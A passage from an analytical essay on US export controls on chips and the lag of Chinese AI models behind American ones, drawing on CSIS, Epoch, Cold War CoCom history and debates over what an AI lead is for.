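| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
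| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Overall judgement | At least 4 months |

The two indexes give different results because they measure different things. The firm Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its index to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, with weights chosen by hand. Epoch's index accounts for how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index for general ability and treats Artificial Analysis's as a guide to everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 did worse on advanced mathematics, where it trailed an American model seven months older. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers also found it "significantly below" the frontier in cybersecurity.

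Many news reports give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence as saying that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. By October it was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

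The gap between two models' scores necessarily shrinks as both approach the top of a test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, CAISI recorded 90 percent for DeepSeek V4 and 96 percent for GPT-5.5. The gap is six points, but DeepSeek V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem as long as the tests are hard enough.

Even a lag in months depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The lags in the table are all backward lags, the time since the leader reached the rival's present level. A forward lag is the time the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. By extending the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 estimated that they would take until March 2027 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. That is a forward lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14, compared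 with a backward lag of about five months at the time. The forward estimate is less certain because it is partly a forecast.

How much a lead in months matters also depends on how fast the leader is improving. By one common measure, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks 3.4 times as long as its follower can. If the doubling took seven months, the same lead would mean tasks only twice as long. The lead in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability grows, a point thezvi makes about 2026 by saying that the months are "denser now".

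### What the models would have been like without controls

The lag in models is only five to eight months despite a 16-fold gap in new computing power, partly because following is easier once the leader has shown what works. Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has traced such efforts to Chinese companies, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they gain from it. Distillation needs much less computing power than discovering the same methods independently, so controls on chips do little to stop it.

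Developers can also find ways to use less computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese researchers turned more towards such methods for running and adapting models after the 2022 controls. It also found that, around major US policy events, the number of copies ("forks") developers made of public language-model software rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones.

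The difference comes to about seven extra forks per project per year. This fits the idea that controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, which they can run and modify without an American company's permission. But Beijing was already promoting open source before the chip controls, and the number of forks does not measure how good the resulting models are. Jin and colleagues present their finding as an association, and the evidence does not establish that the controls caused the increase.

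The only estimate of how a control would affect a Chinese model developer comes from Moonshot, which forecast that its usual six months between major releases would at least double without overseas computing, according to The Business Times. If the interval doubled and each release still came equally close to the frontier, Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months, because it would fall further behind while waiting for its next model. If each release brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance at half its former pace and fall another six months behind every year. The actual effect would probably be somewhere between the two, and either would be large compared with the present lag.

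The controls have probably made Chinese models somewhat worse than they would otherwise have been, though access to rented and older chips probably limited the effect. The narrowing of the gap in 2026 is consistent with this.

### Toolmakers' sales and Chinese substitutes

Critics of the controls mainly predicted that American firms would lose Chinese revenue and have less to spend on research. For chip-making equipment, the CSIS study found no sign of this up to 2024. The combined Chinese revenue of the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the leading Japanese toolmakers also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

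Part of this growth came from Chinese chip makers buying tools earlier than they otherwise would have, because they expected controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that these customers would probably cut their purchases soon. CSIS argues that total demand for tools depends on how many chips the world needs, so a factory that China cannot build will go up elsewhere. ASML's finance chief told investors much the same. But that demand protects toolmakers only as long as the factories elsewhere use the same suppliers, and it does not help a company that loses Chinese customers to a Chinese rival.

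Revenue is also an indirect measure of innovation. CSIS's figures weaken the claim that controls deprived American toolmakers of research money, but they do not show what those companies would have invented with even higher sales. Nvidia, a chip designer, took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold H20 chips in 2025, according to Jin and colleagues, but growth in its sales elsewhere soon far exceeded that loss.

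American satellite makers fared worse under earlier export controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, as the restrictions encouraged foreign firms to design satellites without American parts. Other causes may have contributed. Satellite buyers also had good alternatives in Europe, whereas the best chip-making tools still come from a few companies in three countries. The satellite case suggests that controls can reduce sales gradually, with losses appearing well after the period that CSIS studied.

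CSIS did find one large and early harm, the loss of American manufacturing jobs. Early controls applied mainly to goods leaving the United States, so American toolmakers expanded their factories in Singapore and Malaysia and kept the revenue. CSIS divided these companies' sales to China by the value of the tools shipped there from the United States. The ratio rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024. If the two sets of data match, about 90 percent of the tools were shipped from the United States in 2016, but only about a third were in 2024.

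China's shift to domestic equipment is harder to attribute to the controls. In 2015, three years before the Trump administration's first big chip restrictions, a government roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips and to make immersion lithography machines by 2025, and to make EUV machines by 2030. CSIS estimated that Chinese toolmakers had only 9.6 percent of their home market and 3.2 percent of the world market in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put their home share at 15 percent. Both estimates of the home share are well above the 3 percent of 2006, but that share was mostly in older kinds of equipment.

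CSIS also collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, but the growth rate fell slightly after 2021. If the controls had caused the boom, one would expect the growth rate to rise. However, the data exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be among the biggest spenders.

There is better evidence that controls changed what Chinese customers wanted. In 2019 the flash memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology from its production. No significant US export control applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to US action against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, the year before. CSIS's sources say some Chinese customers now require toolmakers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains.

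Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study, concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its aim of replacing foreign tools. He argues that selling China nuclear submarines would not lengthen the American lead in submarines, even if it raised revenue and weakened Chinese shipbuilders. The comparison is of limited use because submarine makers don't depend on commercial exports to pay for research. His examples of solar panels and electric cars are more persuasive. China came to dominate solar manufacturing and built a strong car industry without American controls to provoke it, which suggests that open trade would not have kept its chip industry dependent. But YMTC's campaign shows that the threat of controls gave domestic suppliers customers they might not otherwise have had.

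### CoCom's record against the Soviet Union

Supporters and critics of the present controls both cite CoCom, since the Soviet Union ended up far behind in electronics. Lind and Mastanduno argue that it fell behind mainly "because its dysfunctional economic system" could not absorb, spread or commercialise the technology it obtained, rather than because it was denied technology.

The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite the controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Western firms also sold controlled goods. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers.

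Soviet factories made poor use of the Western technology they got. Installing a new process put managers at risk of missing their production quotas. Engineers tried to copy whole Western plants, but the technology had advanced by the time they finished. At one chemical plant, managers insisted that the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning three times counterclockwise.

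The study's figures suggest a larger role for denial than its main claim does. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If acquiring Western technology removed about six years of the lead, denial mattered a good deal wherever it held. But the Pentagon had an interest in stressing Soviet theft, and its figures do not fit well with those of Maurice Mountain, who had directed its export control work. In 1978 Mountain estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, whose history of Soviet technology imports the study calls authoritative, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. The economic explanation likely accounts for more of the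 lead than denial does, but denial seems to have helped.

Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to work less well against China, whose companies compete at the frontier and learn quickly from foreign technology. This is a strong point about how long controls can last. But a country that uses technology well also gains more from each machine it acquires, so China's skill makes denial more valuable as well as more difficult. Some of the goods also differ from the chips and plans that a Soviet agent could send home. An EUV machine comes from one company and needs that company's engineers to keep it running.

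They also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, and give DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek did find ways to save computing power, but it trained its early models on H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what happens when controls keep good chips out.

The study's comparison of alliances is less open to dispute. CoCom's members quarrelled even though they faced the Soviet army in Europe and trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of their total. When Washington applied its controls to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the companies to ignore them. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend". China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate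 by withholding minerals that their industries need. The study quotes a former Biden administration official as saying that the Netherlands had agreed to restrict its exports only "under significant duress". The support of five governments for the Dutch against the MATCH Act in November 2026 suggests that such pressure is putting more strain on Washington's alliances.

### What a lead in AI is for

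People who want a lead in AI disagree about its purpose, and the purpose affects how long a lead has to be.

Anthropic and some other supporters of tight controls want a lead partly so that American developers can slow down to make powerful systems safe without being overtaken. The relevant measure is the forward lag. If Chinese developers need 11 months to reach an American model's present level, its developer could in principle spend some of those months on testing. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing already delays American companies by about a month compared with Chinese ones. The lead could last longer than expected if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because a pause would leave them without a better model to learn from.

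Export controls can't fix one weakness in this argument, which is that American companies also compete with each other. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores have followed almost the same path in scaling01's comparison on the Artificial Analysis index. An American company that pauses for six months keeps its position against China but loses it to an American competitor. A national lead therefore gives time for safety only if something, such as a law or an agreement among the leading American companies, also makes them slow down together.

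For military purposes, total computing power probably matters more than a few months' difference between the best models, because an army that wants to run a million copies of an AI system needs enough chips to run them. The controls have had their greatest effect on computing power. Lind and Mastanduno caution that a rival can be dangerous even when it is behind. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in technology for decades and threatened NATO throughout.

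A third group thinks that pursuing a lead makes everyone less safe. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against dropping safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects three assumptions behind that policy: that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that speed improves national security on balance. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for such a short-lived advantage. He also argues that faster development spreads dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, to people whom no national lead will restrain.

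His figures are percentage gaps in test scores, which shrink as models approach the top of a test. Measured in months, the American lead persisted between 2023 and 2025, because American developers kept advancing as Chinese ones reached their earlier level. But Chinese developers took only about seven months on average to match any particular ability, which supports Abiri's point about dangerous abilities. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months.

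Abiri argues mainly against deregulation, and a government could restrict chip exports while strictly regulating its own developers. The two policies may support each other if a longer lead makes officials less afraid to regulate. But officials may also justify the controls by describing a race that the country must not lose, and companies may then use that description to resist safety rules at home. OpenAI and Google both cited the competition when they advised the US government on its AI plans in 2025.
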